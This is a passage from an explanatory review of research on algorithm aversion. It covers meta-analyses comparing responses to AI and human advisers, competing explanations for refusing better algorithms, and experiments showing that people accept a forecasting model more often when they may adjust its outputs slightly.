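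Two differences make the human adviser more attractive in the dating ads than in the experiment where people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction, so the two results need not conflict. Participants in the experiment were predicting a stranger's ratings on a 100-point scale, and the human advice came from 48 other strangers. Someone who clicks on a dating ad wants help with their own life and may picture the human adviser as a professional.

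### The average across hundreds of comparisons

Three research teams have pooled experiments that compare responses to AI with responses to humans. They express each result as Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual responses are spread. A negative d means that people responded better to humans.

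*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found a small average preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). If people rated their willingness to use a service from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average rating would be about 0.3 points lower for AI than for a human. A randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference.

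Individual studies vary widely around this average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the output Zehnle and colleagues published from their analysis, gives a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78, the range where the true effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them favour AI. The average preference for humans is therefore a poor guide to what people will do in a particular case.

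Some of the variation depends on whether researchers compared the algorithm with an expert. The average effect was −0.27 for experts and 0.01 for non-experts, and four-fifths of the effects came from comparisons with experts. Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, which may be one reason they found appreciation. A patient may prefer a doctor to a program, and a student may prefer a program to another student's guess, even if both have the same opinion of algorithms.

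The evidence for the objective–subjective distinction was weaker. The average was −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Castelo and colleagues changed how they described a single task, which is a cleaner test than comparing studies that differ in many ways. Their effect may still be real, but it doesn't explain much of the variation across studies.

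Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with 119,358 participants and found an average effect of −0.15. They asked whether people judge AI as a tool, by how useful it is, or as an agent, partly by the standards they would apply to a person. Acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people saw the AI as more capable than humans, after adjusting for the other features they coded, which fits the view that people judge AI as a tool. But people were less accepting of AI in moral decisions and of AI that imitated human looks or speech, which fits the view that they judge it as an agent.

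People also accepted AI less, by 0.34 standard deviations, when it carried out decisions than when it only gave advice. Zehnle and colleagues similarly found average effects of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. A wish to keep control could produce this pattern. However, each effect compares an AI with a human, so if both had the same authority, much of any general dislike of handing over decisions would cancel out. The remaining difference would reflect a particular reluctance to let machines decide, or a belief that machines need more supervision. Li and colleagues also found no clear difference in acceptance between AI systems that involved users heavily and those that did not, so giving users a larger role does not seem to be enough to raise acceptance.

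### A framework for predicting who wins

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues tried to predict when people will prefer AI to humans, using 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personalization, meaning treatment adapted to someone's individual circumstances. The average effect favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

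According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or working out which period a painting comes from. They are reluctant to use it to diagnose skin cancer or recommend films because they want someone to consider them as individuals, even though AI does these tasks at least as well as people.

On average, people prefer humans for tasks that seem to need personalization, even when AI seems more capable, which suggests that capability isn't all that matters to them. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an average effect of −0.43 for these tasks after removing eight outliers, about as negative as for tasks where AI seems less capable. That average is based on only 27 effects from 14 samples, but it was −0.36 across 56 effects when Qin and colleagues used a different cutoff between high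 and low ratings.

A weakness of the framework is that coders, rather than the participants, rated how capable AI was in each setting and how much personalization the task needed. The coders may not have shared the participants' views, especially in older studies, whose participants knew much weaker AI. The analysis therefore shows that certain kinds of task are associated with a preference for humans, but it can't show that a particular participant rejected an AI while believing it was better. A participant who preferred a doctor, for example, may have thought that a doctor who knows her history would make a more accurate diagnosis.

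The three teams drew on much of the same literature, so their results don't independently confirm each other. They also disagree on some points. Zehnle and colleagues found that resistance was strongest toward robots, with an average of −0.83, although from only 13 effects, while Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. The more detailed conclusions evidently depend a good deal on which experiments a team includes and how it classifies them.

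### What these averages say about strict aversion

Studies of whether people prefer humans to algorithms provide little evidence about how people respond to algorithms that perform better, because few of the studies establish that the algorithm does perform better. Of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, 35 involved AI that they classed as superior to the human, 102 involved AI they classed as equivalent, and 28 involved AI they classed as inferior. The remaining 275 had no classification. In Li and colleagues' analysis, 21 of the 287 effects involved an AI that people saw as more capable.

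For superior AI, the average was −0.11, with a margin of error from about −0.31 to 0.09, which is compatible with a modest preference for humans or no preference. For AI that was only equivalent, the average was −0.23. This is better evidence that something other than performance makes people reluctant to use AI, but choosing an equally good human isn't strict aversion, because it doesn't worsen performance.

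Many studies also asked people for their feelings or opinions with nothing at stake. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, only 67 effects came from observed behaviour, and 52 came from studies that gave participants an incentive to answer truthfully. The average effects were −0.14 and −0.16 respectively, and neither was clearly different from zero. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI more when they could earn extra for performing well. But after adjusting for other features of the studies, they found that acceptance was lower for behaviour than for attitudes, so we can't assume that people use AI more readily than their stated attitudes suggest.

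Strict aversion could be common even if the average effect were near zero. Suppose an algorithm is clearly better than a human adviser and 100 people choose between them. If 50 choose each, there is no overall preference and d is zero, but 50 people have turned down the better option. Even if 66 choose the algorithm, 34 have still chosen the worse adviser. To measure strict aversion, researchers have to compare people's choices with the ones that would have served them best, but the pooled studies compare responses to AI with responses to humans.

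### Changes over time

The preference for humans seems to have weakened. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.47 in studies from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence and performance rose from −0.31 in the second half of the 2010s to 0.02 in the latest period. Feelings about AI improved even more, from −0.60 to −0.17, but were still slightly negative. Behaviour towards AI was also slightly negative, at −0.19. People no longer seem to think AI is less competent than humans, but they still seem slightly less comfortable with it.

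Li and colleagues found a rise of 0.02 per year after adjusting for the kinds of AI and task studied. Over ten years that adds up to 0.2, slightly more than the average gap in their data. Without the adjustment, a trend across publications could appear simply because researchers began to ask different questions. The adjustment can't remove every such difference, though, and none of the teams followed the same people over time.

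The data also stop early. The latest studies in the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues are from 2023, although the last period in their tables runs to 2025, and the newest articles that Qin and colleagues included are from 2022. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's university, describes a decline in resistance "especially since 2022", when ChatGPT appeared. That claim can rest on at most two years of publications, and some of those experiments would have taken place earlier.

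Newer evidence fits the trend but is too limited to extend it to 2026. In Antoniou's preregistered online experiment from 2025, people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them, and showed no general preference for the human answers. The experiment tested how people judge finished answers, and someone may be happy with an AI's answer but still not want an AI to make a decision for them.

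Better AI models could reduce the general preference for humans while increasing strict aversion. Suppose that 60% of patients in 2015 preferred a doctor to a less accurate program. None of them showed strict aversion, because the doctor was more accurate. If the program has since overtaken the doctor in accuracy and only 40% of patients still prefer the doctor, the general preference for humans has fallen, but strict aversion has risen from zero to 40%. A survey that recorded only preferences would show the fall, but not that 40% of patients now prefer the less accurate option.

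## Which explanations of the aversion do not involve control?

When a patient chooses a doctor over a more accurate program, she doesn't make the diagnosis either way, so she isn't trying to keep the decision for herself. Researchers have proposed several other reasons for such choices. These reasons could also explain why an admissions officer refuses to use a formula, so they have to be ruled out before her refusal counts as evidence that she wants control.

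### The hope of an almost exact answer

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) proposes that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. A forecast off by two feels much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast off by 12 feels hardly worse than one off by 10. People who feel this way will take risks for the chance of an almost exact answer.

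Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, illustrates the idea with a formula for the penalty that a person attaches to an error of size e:

P(e) = e^α

With α = 1, the penalty grows in proportion to the error. With α = 2, it is the squared error, which many statistical models minimise. Values between 0 and 1 give diminishing sensitivity. People then prefer the forecaster with the lowest average penalty.

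Suppose a formula misses every applicant's true percentile by 9 points. A colleague misses by 1 point for six applicants in ten, but by 25 points for the other four.

| How errors count | Formula's average penalty | Colleague's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (α = 2) | 81 | 250.6 |
| Absolute error (α = 1) | 9 | 10.6 |
| Diminishing sensitivity (α = 1/2) | 3 | 2.6 |

The colleague is worse on average, and far worse if large errors do serious harm. An officer with α = 1/2 who judges both forecasters' records correctly will still prefer the colleague.

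The cleanest tests offer a choice between two models, so that neither a wish for control nor a dislike of machines can affect the result. In one of Dietvorst's experiments, 502 people watched two models make nine practice forecasts. One was exactly right six times and was off by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The second was never exactly right but had a smaller average squared error. The bonus fell by one cent per unit of squared error, so choosing the first model cost about six cents on average, but 87% of participants chose it.

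However, people don't care only about perfect forecasts. In another experiment, 92% of participants preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was exactly right in two of ten forecasts and off by four or eight in the others.

In a further experiment, 501 people chose between a model's forecasts and their own. They had first practised 20 times on a "number machine" that turned three inputs into one output, with some random variation. For half of them the model was always off by one, and for the other half it was off by zero or two with equal probability. Both versions had the same average error and earned the same expected bonus, but 36% of the first group used the model, compared with 51% of the second. Participants' own forecasts were off by 1.77 on average, so most people who refused either version were giving up money. Diminishing sensitivity explains the 15-point difference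 between the groups, but it is a much weaker explanation for why 49% of the second group turned down a model that was exactly right half the time.

Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, the 2020 paper found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants were less willing even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. If so, better technology won't remove the aversion in fields such as investing, the two researchers argue in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*. Near-perfect forecasts will stay rare in those fields because no algorithm can predict pure chance.

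Two findings limit the scope of this explanation. In the 2015 airline experiments, many people bet on themselves even though they thought the model was more likely to be exactly right. A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism*, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in the errors people would accept from algorithms. But the survey concerned how often an algorithm makes a wrong decision, not how far a forecast is from the truth.

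People may also judge the algorithm against a target instead of comparing it with the alternative. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants who heard that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. A driver makes the same mistake if she rejects a self-driving car because it sometimes crashes, without asking how often she would crash.

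### The belief that only people learn

Participants in 2015 rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes, which could make an algorithm's errors seem more permanent than a person's.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people respond differently to an algorithm that visibly improves. The 452 participants played a call-centre manager forecasting the number of calls on a given day. After eight practice rounds, they made a final, paid forecast, saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some participants had not seen the adviser before, some had watched it make errors of around 5.5% with no trend, and some had watched its errors fall from 12% to under 5%. The table shows the average weight participants gave to the advice.

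| Experience with the adviser | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Eight rounds, no improvement | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Eight rounds, steady improvement | 0.55 | 0.64 |

An algorithm that didn't improve lost almost half its influence on participants after they watched it perform. An algorithm that improved kept most of its influence, even though its average error over the eight practice rounds was slightly larger. Both had about the same error in the last practice round, so recent accuracy can't explain the difference. A wish for control can't explain it either, because every participant made the final decision.

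Participants may have expected the errors to keep falling. But that expectation should also have increased the weight they gave to the improving human's advice, which was, if anything, lower than without improvement. The result fits the idea that people assume a human can learn but need to see that an algorithm can. The evidence that they penalised the algorithm more than an equally accurate human is weaker, since the gap between 0.64 and 0.40 was only marginally significant.

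*How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven preregistered studies. According to The Living Library, people trusted an algorithm more after seeing that it could learn from past mistakes. But when Milczarski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess tattoo designs, participants favoured consistently good work over work that had started badly and improved. They showed no general preference for human artists.

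This explanation also doesn't account for people who refuse an algorithm before they have seen it make a mistake. And the students in Wolfsburg came to use their algorithm more often, even though they knew its success rate was fixed.

### Overconfidence and other mistaken beliefs

The officer may reject the formula because she overestimates herself. Filiz and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and algorithm aversion are closely related, since people often trust themselves despite clear signs that they can't beat the algorithm over time.

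People's beliefs about the algorithm matter as well as their beliefs about themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured both before each decision. They asked 240 people to check grammar, plan a day trip and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each task. In every round, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

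People delegated more when they expected the AI to be right, and less when they were confident in themselves. In a regression that included both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the AI and −1.54 for self-confidence. A ten-point rise in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy would therefore raise her chance of delegating from 50% to about 55%, while a ten-point rise in her self-confidence would lower it from 50% to about 46%.

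The beliefs were often out of date. After each answer, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, requires. If someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had already seen nine answers, one more correct answer should raise her estimate to 64%, but a typical participant would raise it only to about 62%. Impressions also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task ten points more sceptical began the next about three points more sceptical, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another. A person can therefore reject a good algorithm because the same system did badly at something else.

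Biswas and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the regression can't prove that beliefs caused the choices. A participant who liked answering might also have reported more confidence in her answers. To test for a wish to control, we would also need to know how often people answered for themselves when they thought the AI was better, and a regression like this doesn't show that.

The same doubt applies to overconfidence in general. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that experienced professionals may refuse to recognise an algorithm's superiority because they don't like admitting that their expertise isn't special. Their overconfidence would then be partly a result of their resistance. Overconfidence also can't explain why some people in the 2015 research bet on themselves even though they rated the model above themselves. Experiments in which people can pay to make decisions themselves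 try to separate overconfidence from the value of control by measuring what people believe.

Francis de Véricourt, who studies how people use machines to make decisions, argues in a press release from the German science news service idw that people may wrongly override algorithms because they never get a proper chance to learn how to use them.

### The belief that algorithms overlook what is unusual

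People may accept that an algorithm is better on average and still think it will be worse for them, because they consider themselves exceptions. For example, if an applicant's grades fell sharply in the year her mother was dying and the admissions formula doesn't account for that, it will underrate her, and an admissions officer who reads her file can correct the forecast.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use medical care, and would pay less for it, when a computer provided it instead of a human. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", a concern that AI takes less account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances than a human would. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. The concern did not produce resistance when the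 researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were considering care for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor.

The finding about care for other people is especially useful for separating two explanations, because someone who objects to machines in medicine should also object on a stranger's behalf, while someone who fears being an exception has less reason to. The finding about supporting a doctor is harder to interpret. A wish to decide personally can't explain it, because the patient has no more control when a doctor makes the final decision. But patients might accept the arrangement either because they expect a doctor to notice what is unusual about them or because they want a person to be responsible.

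It is also hard to say when this belief is a mistake, because a formula does not account for anything missing from its data. People err when they see exceptions too often, or when they assume that a human who notices an unusual fact will give it the right weight. Sunstein and Gaffe report some evidence that concerns about uniqueness matter more in the United States than in less individualistic countries, so results from American patients may not hold everywhere.

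### Moral objections and the wish for someone to be answerable

Some people think that a human should decide certain questions even if a machine would decide them better. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which participants objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They objected even when the decisions turned out well, so fear of bad results doesn't fully explain the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice was one of several changes that showed some promise, but the researchers found the aversion hard to eliminate.

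These were mostly judgements about what machines ought to do, and people may set such judgements aside when their own health is at stake. Sunstein and Gaffe add that a moral intuition may rest on a factual belief, such as that an algorithm will miss something relevant. A judge who objects to a bail algorithm on principle might drop the objection if she learned that it considers every factor she does. If she would still object, her objection is moral in a stricter sense. Sunstein and Gaffe also note that the aversion will do the most damage in grave decisions if people resist algorithms most there and algorithms make those decisions better than people do.

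The wish for someone to be answerable is different from the belief that machines lack minds. The family of a patient who dies may want a doctor who has to explain the decision and take the blame for it, whatever they think a program can feel. Researchers could test this by naming a person who must answer for an algorithm's decisions but cannot change them. If this alone made people accept the algorithm, it would show that they wanted accountability rather than human judgment. Responsibility can also push people towards algorithms. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong.

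### Which explanations compete

Sunstein and Gaffe name five main sources of algorithm aversion: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction, a belief that certain human experts have unique knowledge, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a harsher response to errors by algorithms than to errors by people. They say these diverse mechanisms can all be at work. That must be right for a population, since one officer may be overconfident while another has moral objections.

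If the officer is sure that she forecasts better than the formula, that belief is enough to explain why she rejects it, although she may also have a moral objection or a love of control. Overconfidence can't explain why people reject a formula that they accept is better on average. Their refusal could instead come from the hope of an almost exact answer, the belief that this applicant is an exception, a moral objection or a desire for agency.

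Some of these explanations make conflicting predictions about how people will choose between a human and an algorithm with identical errors. People who only want a chance of an almost exact answer should treat the two alike, while people who think only humans learn should prefer the human. Overconfidence and a desire for agency should both affect choices between an algorithm and oneself, but not choices between an algorithm and a stranger, so comparing those choices can't distinguish the two explanations.

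People may also be harder on an algorithm's mistake partly because using an algorithm was the less usual choice. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) point out that comparisons of human and algorithmic mistakes often overlook which method is conventional.

### What should happen when people may adjust the algorithm slightly

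Suppose the officer may now move each of the formula's forecasts up or down by two percentiles. How much this should change her mind depends on why she refused.

| Reason for refusing | Expected effect of the small right to adjust | What should work better |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of an almost exact answer | Large if the formula is usually within a few points, small if it often misses by 20 | A formula with more near-perfect forecasts |
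| Belief that algorithms don't learn | Small, unless she has noticed a small, regular error that she can correct | Seeing the formula improve |
| Overconfidence | Small if she thinks she is much better than the formula | A larger limit, or feedback on her own accuracy |
| Belief that it overlooks unusual cases | Small, because exceptions need large corrections | A right to replace a few forecasts completely |
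| Moral objection or wish for accountability | Large only if she thinks a minor human role is enough, whoever has it | Giving a human the final decision |
| Wish to decide personally | Possibly large, but only if she holds the right herself | More say for her |

The first prediction follows because the penalty rises more slowly as the error grows. With α = 1/2, cutting an error from 2 points to 0 reduces the penalty by 1.41, while cutting it from 22 to 20 reduces the penalty by only 0.22.

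Adjusting a formula's forecasts by at most two points can't reduce their average absolute error by more than two points, which limits what the right to adjust is worth to people who care about average error. An officer who expects the formula to miss by 25 points on average and herself by 20 should still refuse the formula, because even perfect adjustments couldn't bring its average error below 23. But if she expects the formula to miss by 22 and herself by 21, the right to adjust could easily change her mind.

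A big rise in take-up of the model would not prove that people want control, since many might have been close to indifferent between the model and the human. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen the model perform were on average about equally confident in both. To separate a desire for control from an expectation of better forecasts, researchers would need to know what participants expected from each option, and to vary the limit on adjustments. If participants adjust because they expect to improve the forecasts, a limit of ten points should attract more of them than a limit of two. If they only want some say in the result, the size of the limit should matter much less.

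## Do people accept an algorithm once they may adjust it slightly?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that many more people chose a statistical model when they could adjust its forecasts. The second of its three experiments limited adjustments to ten, five or two percentiles, and almost as many people chose the model with a limit of two as with a limit of ten.

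### The laboratory experiment

In the first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory forecast the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school seniors on a standardized maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could also use a model that analysts had built from the same nine facts about thousands of seniors. The researchers told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, whereas the 2015 participants had learned about their model's errors by watching it perform.

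Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was five percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional five percentiles of error, so anyone with an average error above 25 percentiles earned nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. People in the "can't-change" group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. The "adjust-by-10" group had the same choice, but anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to ten percentiles. In the "change-10" group, anyone who chose the model could replace ten of its 20 forecasts with any number they liked. People in the "use-freely" group saw the model's forecast for every student and entered whatever forecast they wanted, without first choosing between the model's forecasts and their own.

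Participants chose once, before making any forecasts. The model was the choice of 32% of the can't-change group, compared with 76% of the adjust-by-10 group and 73% of the change-10 group.

As in Wolfsburg, far fewer people accepted an algorithm they knew to be imperfect than had accepted an untried model in 2015. The tasks differ, but knowing that an algorithm makes errors apparently puts people off even if they haven't seen it fail.

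People who could adjust the model's forecasts did so often, but generally by less than they were allowed to. Those who chose the model in the adjust-by-10 group moved its forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average, less than half the 10 allowed. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also report an average of 5.16 percentiles for only the forecasts that participants changed. Together, the two averages imply that participants changed about nine forecasts in ten. In the change-10 group, those who chose the model replaced 8.54 of its forecasts on average, and only 39% used all ten replacements. Even the use-freely group, which had no limit, stayed within an average of 8.18 percentiles of the model's forecasts.

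The earlier draft also describes a larger online experiment, in which 1,040 people forecast how US states rank by number of airline passengers. The model was off by 4.3 ranks on average. When participants couldn't change its forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% when they could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks and 77% when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. Participants again tended to change less than they were allowed to. Those with the five-rank limit moved the forecasts by 1.83 ranks on average, and 31% of those who could replace ten forecasts replaced all ten.

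### Limits of ten, five and two percentiles

The second experiment in the published paper used the test scores again, with 816 people recruited online and a top bonus of 50 cents. One group could not change the model's forecasts, and the other three could adjust each forecast by up to ten, five or two percentiles. In the group that couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those with a limit of ten or five percentiles and 68% of those with a limit of two.

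The three percentages don't differ significantly, but the experiment could have missed a real difference. With about 208 people in each group, the three-point gap between the widest and narrowest limits has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so take-up could be up to 12 points higher with the widest limit, or slightly lower. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may have been slightly sensitive to the limit. Letting people adjust forecasts by up to two percentiles raised take-up by 21 points (give or take about nine), and allowing another eight percentiles added much less, if anything. The researchers found the same insensitivity in a supplementary experiment that varied how many forecasts people could replace.

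Participants who chose the model moved its forecasts by 5.00 percentiles on average when the limit was ten, 2.61 when it was five and 1.33 when it was two. This surprised Dietvorst and colleagues, because if people typically want to move a forecast by five percentiles, those who may move it by only two should nearly always move it by the full two.

Suppose the adjustments people wanted were spread evenly between zero and ten. If a tighter limit only reduced the larger ones to the limit, the average would be 3.75 under a limit of five and 1.8 under a limit of two. The actual averages were about 30% lower in both cases. People seem to have adjusted by some fraction of whatever limit they were given. An admissions officer who was convinced that the formula had placed an applicant eight percentiles too low would raise the forecast by the full two percentiles allowed, not by one. Many of the adjustments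 therefore probably didn't come from a definite belief about how wrong the model was.

### After a round of experience

Participants in the first two experiments chose before they had used the model. The third experiment tested what 818 people online would choose after they had used the model and learned how large the errors were. It had two rounds of ten forecasts, with the same task and a bonus of up to 50 cents in each round.

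In the first round, participants could not choose their method. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter could change the forecasts freely. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence that it had performed well, before learning their average error and bonus.

People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than people who couldn't, by about half a standard deviation. They were hardly more confident that their method had performed well, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. This gap between satisfaction and confidence is some of the best evidence in the paper that people value adjusting for more than the accuracy they expect from it. A simpler explanation is that participants who had to use the unchanged model may have been less satisfied because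 they had nothing to do. They made no forecasts in this round and only looked at ten students and ten numbers.

People who could adjust the algorithm's output by up to ten percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could adjust it without limit. But each person had used only one method, so those with the limit were not comparing it with unlimited adjustment.

For the second round, participants chose between the unchanged model, their own forecasts made without seeing the model's, and a method that combined the two. In the combined method, some could adjust the model's forecasts only within the limit of ten, and others could use them freely. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way, and the other 11% to 19% relied on their own forecasts. Among people who had already been adjusting, 53% of those with the limit and 51% of those without it chose to keep their method,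 so the limit did not make people more likely to switch.

These figures look far better for the model than those from 2015, when most people who had seen a model perform abandoned it. But everyone in the second round could choose a combined method, and no group had to choose between the unchanged model and their own judgment. The experiment therefore can't show how many people the combined method kept from abandoning the model. Some may also have picked it because it was the middle option of three.

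Of the people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. The people who could adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and estimated its average error to be lower relative to their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who are happier with a method may come to think better of the model it uses.

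The researchers point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because people who had used the unchanged model had received no feedback on their own forecasts and could still imagine that they would do well. In the first two experiments, the researchers found no interesting differences between the groups in confidence or in estimates of error, so the right to adjust a model doesn't reliably improve people's opinion of it.

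The 30% also cast some doubt on the idea that people want control. These participants had been allowed to adjust the algorithm and could have kept that right without penalty, but they gave it up. They may have concluded that their adjustments did not help, or wanted to save themselves the effort. Either way, they did not value having a say enough to keep it.

### A replication with bicycle rentals

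In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the basic comparison in a preregistered study with a different task and a more flexible kind of model. Their 280 participants forecast how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the time of day, type of day, weather, temperature, humidity and wind speed, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. Hourly rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. Participants knew that the model was off by 80 rentals on average.

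One hundred participants could change the model's forecasts freely, so, as in the original laboratory experiment, they had no choice to make about using it. The other 180 chose whether to use the model. Of the 92 who could not change its forecasts, 47 (51.1%) chose it, compared with 65 (73.9%) of the 88 who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 to 37 points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

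Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the model more readily if they understood it. About half of the participants saw charts of how each of the six facts raised or lowered the model's forecasts. Among participants given a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had expected a clear increase.

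Explanations may still be useful despite this result. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18, and the comparison pools people who could adjust the model with people who couldn't. Participants also saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers didn't measure how closely anyone studied them. A chart of how temperature generally affects rentals may not help someone decide whether to trust the forecast for a particular rainy Tuesday.

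The replication supports the finding that people are more likely to use an algorithm if they may adjust its forecasts, but it doesn't test whether permission to make very small adjustments is enough. Its limit of 50 bicycles is generous for a model that is off by 80 on average. The table compares the limits in all these experiments with the average error of the model.

| Experiment | Limit on each adjustment | Limit as a share of the model's average error | Take-up without the right | Take-up with the right |
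|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, test scores | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Online, test scores | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Online, test scores | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Online, test scores | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Online, airline passengers | 5 ranks | 116% | 47% | 75% |
| Online, bicycle rentals | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

The claim that people will accept an algorithm if they can adjust it "even slightly" depends mostly on one group of about 208 people, who could change each forecast by at most two percentiles. In the airline experiment, the limit was larger than the model's average error, so a participant with perfect judgment could have fully corrected most of the forecasts.

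Acceptance rates also varied much less when people could adjust the model than when they could not. On the same test-score task, 32% of participants in the laboratory and 47% online accepted the unchanged model, while between 68% and 76% accepted an adjustable one. Because the increase depends so heavily on the starting rate, neither 44 points nor 21 points is a general estimate of the effect of letting people adjust a model.

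### What a right to adjust by two percentiles is worth

In the abstract of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that the preference for adjustable models is a sign of "a desire for some control" over the outcome rather than greater control. They argue that if people valued the right to adjust a model for the corrections it allowed, a right to make larger corrections should have attracted more of them.

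An adjustable model is at least as good an option as the same model unchanged, because anyone who chooses it can leave every forecast alone. The rise in take-up is therefore unsurprising, and only its size can be evidence about a desire for control. To judge that size, we need to know how much money the right to adjust forecasts by two percentiles could be worth.

Adjusting forecasts by up to two percentiles can lower the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, if the participant moves every forecast in the right direction. In the online experiment, the bonus fell by 10 cents for every five percentiles of average error, so the best possible adjustments would have raised it by about 4 cents.

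Those 4 cents are an average, because the bonus fell in steps of 10 cents. Any average error between 15 and 20 percentiles earned 20 cents, so a participant who cut hers from 17.5 to 15.5 would have gained nothing, while one who cut hers from 16.5 to 14.5 would have gained 10 cents. A two-percentile improvement crosses a step about two times in five, so the average gain is about 4 cents.

Nobody can adjust perfectly. Suppose that a participant moves every forecast by the full limit L, that she picks the right direction with probability p, and that the model's errors are all larger than L. Then:

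expected fall in average error = L × (2p − 1)

At p = 0.5 she is guessing and gains nothing. If she is right 60% of the time, adjusting by the full two percentiles lowers her average error by 0.4 percentiles, which is worth less than a cent. The participants moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, and with adjustments of that size, being right 60% of the time would be worth about half a cent.

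Even 4 cents is little compared with the top bonus of 50 cents, though it is a larger share of what people could realistically expect, since participants who had to use the unchanged model earned about 19 cents a round in the third experiment. Only someone who expected never to adjust in the wrong direction could count on gaining that much. For everyone else, the right to adjust the model was worth a cent or two, in a study that paid a dollar for taking part, and it still raised take-up by 21 percentage points.

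This makes several explanations for algorithm aversion unlikely reasons for the increase. If people had refused the model mainly because they thought it overlooked unusual students, the right to replace ten forecasts should have attracted the most people. But it attracted about as many as the right to make limited adjustments, both in the laboratory (73% and 76%) and in the airline experiment (77% and 75%).

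The hope of an almost exact answer doesn't explain this result well either. With the square-root penalty used earlier (α = 1/2), cutting an error from 17.5 to 15.5 lowers the penalty by about 6%, from 4.18 to 3.94. These explanations may still apply to the 29–32% of people who turned down the model even when they could adjust it.

### Other ways to read the result

A wish for some control would explain why letting people adjust the algorithm slightly had such a large effect. Other explanations are possible, and some would also explain why the limit on adjustments made so little difference.

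#### Near-indifference

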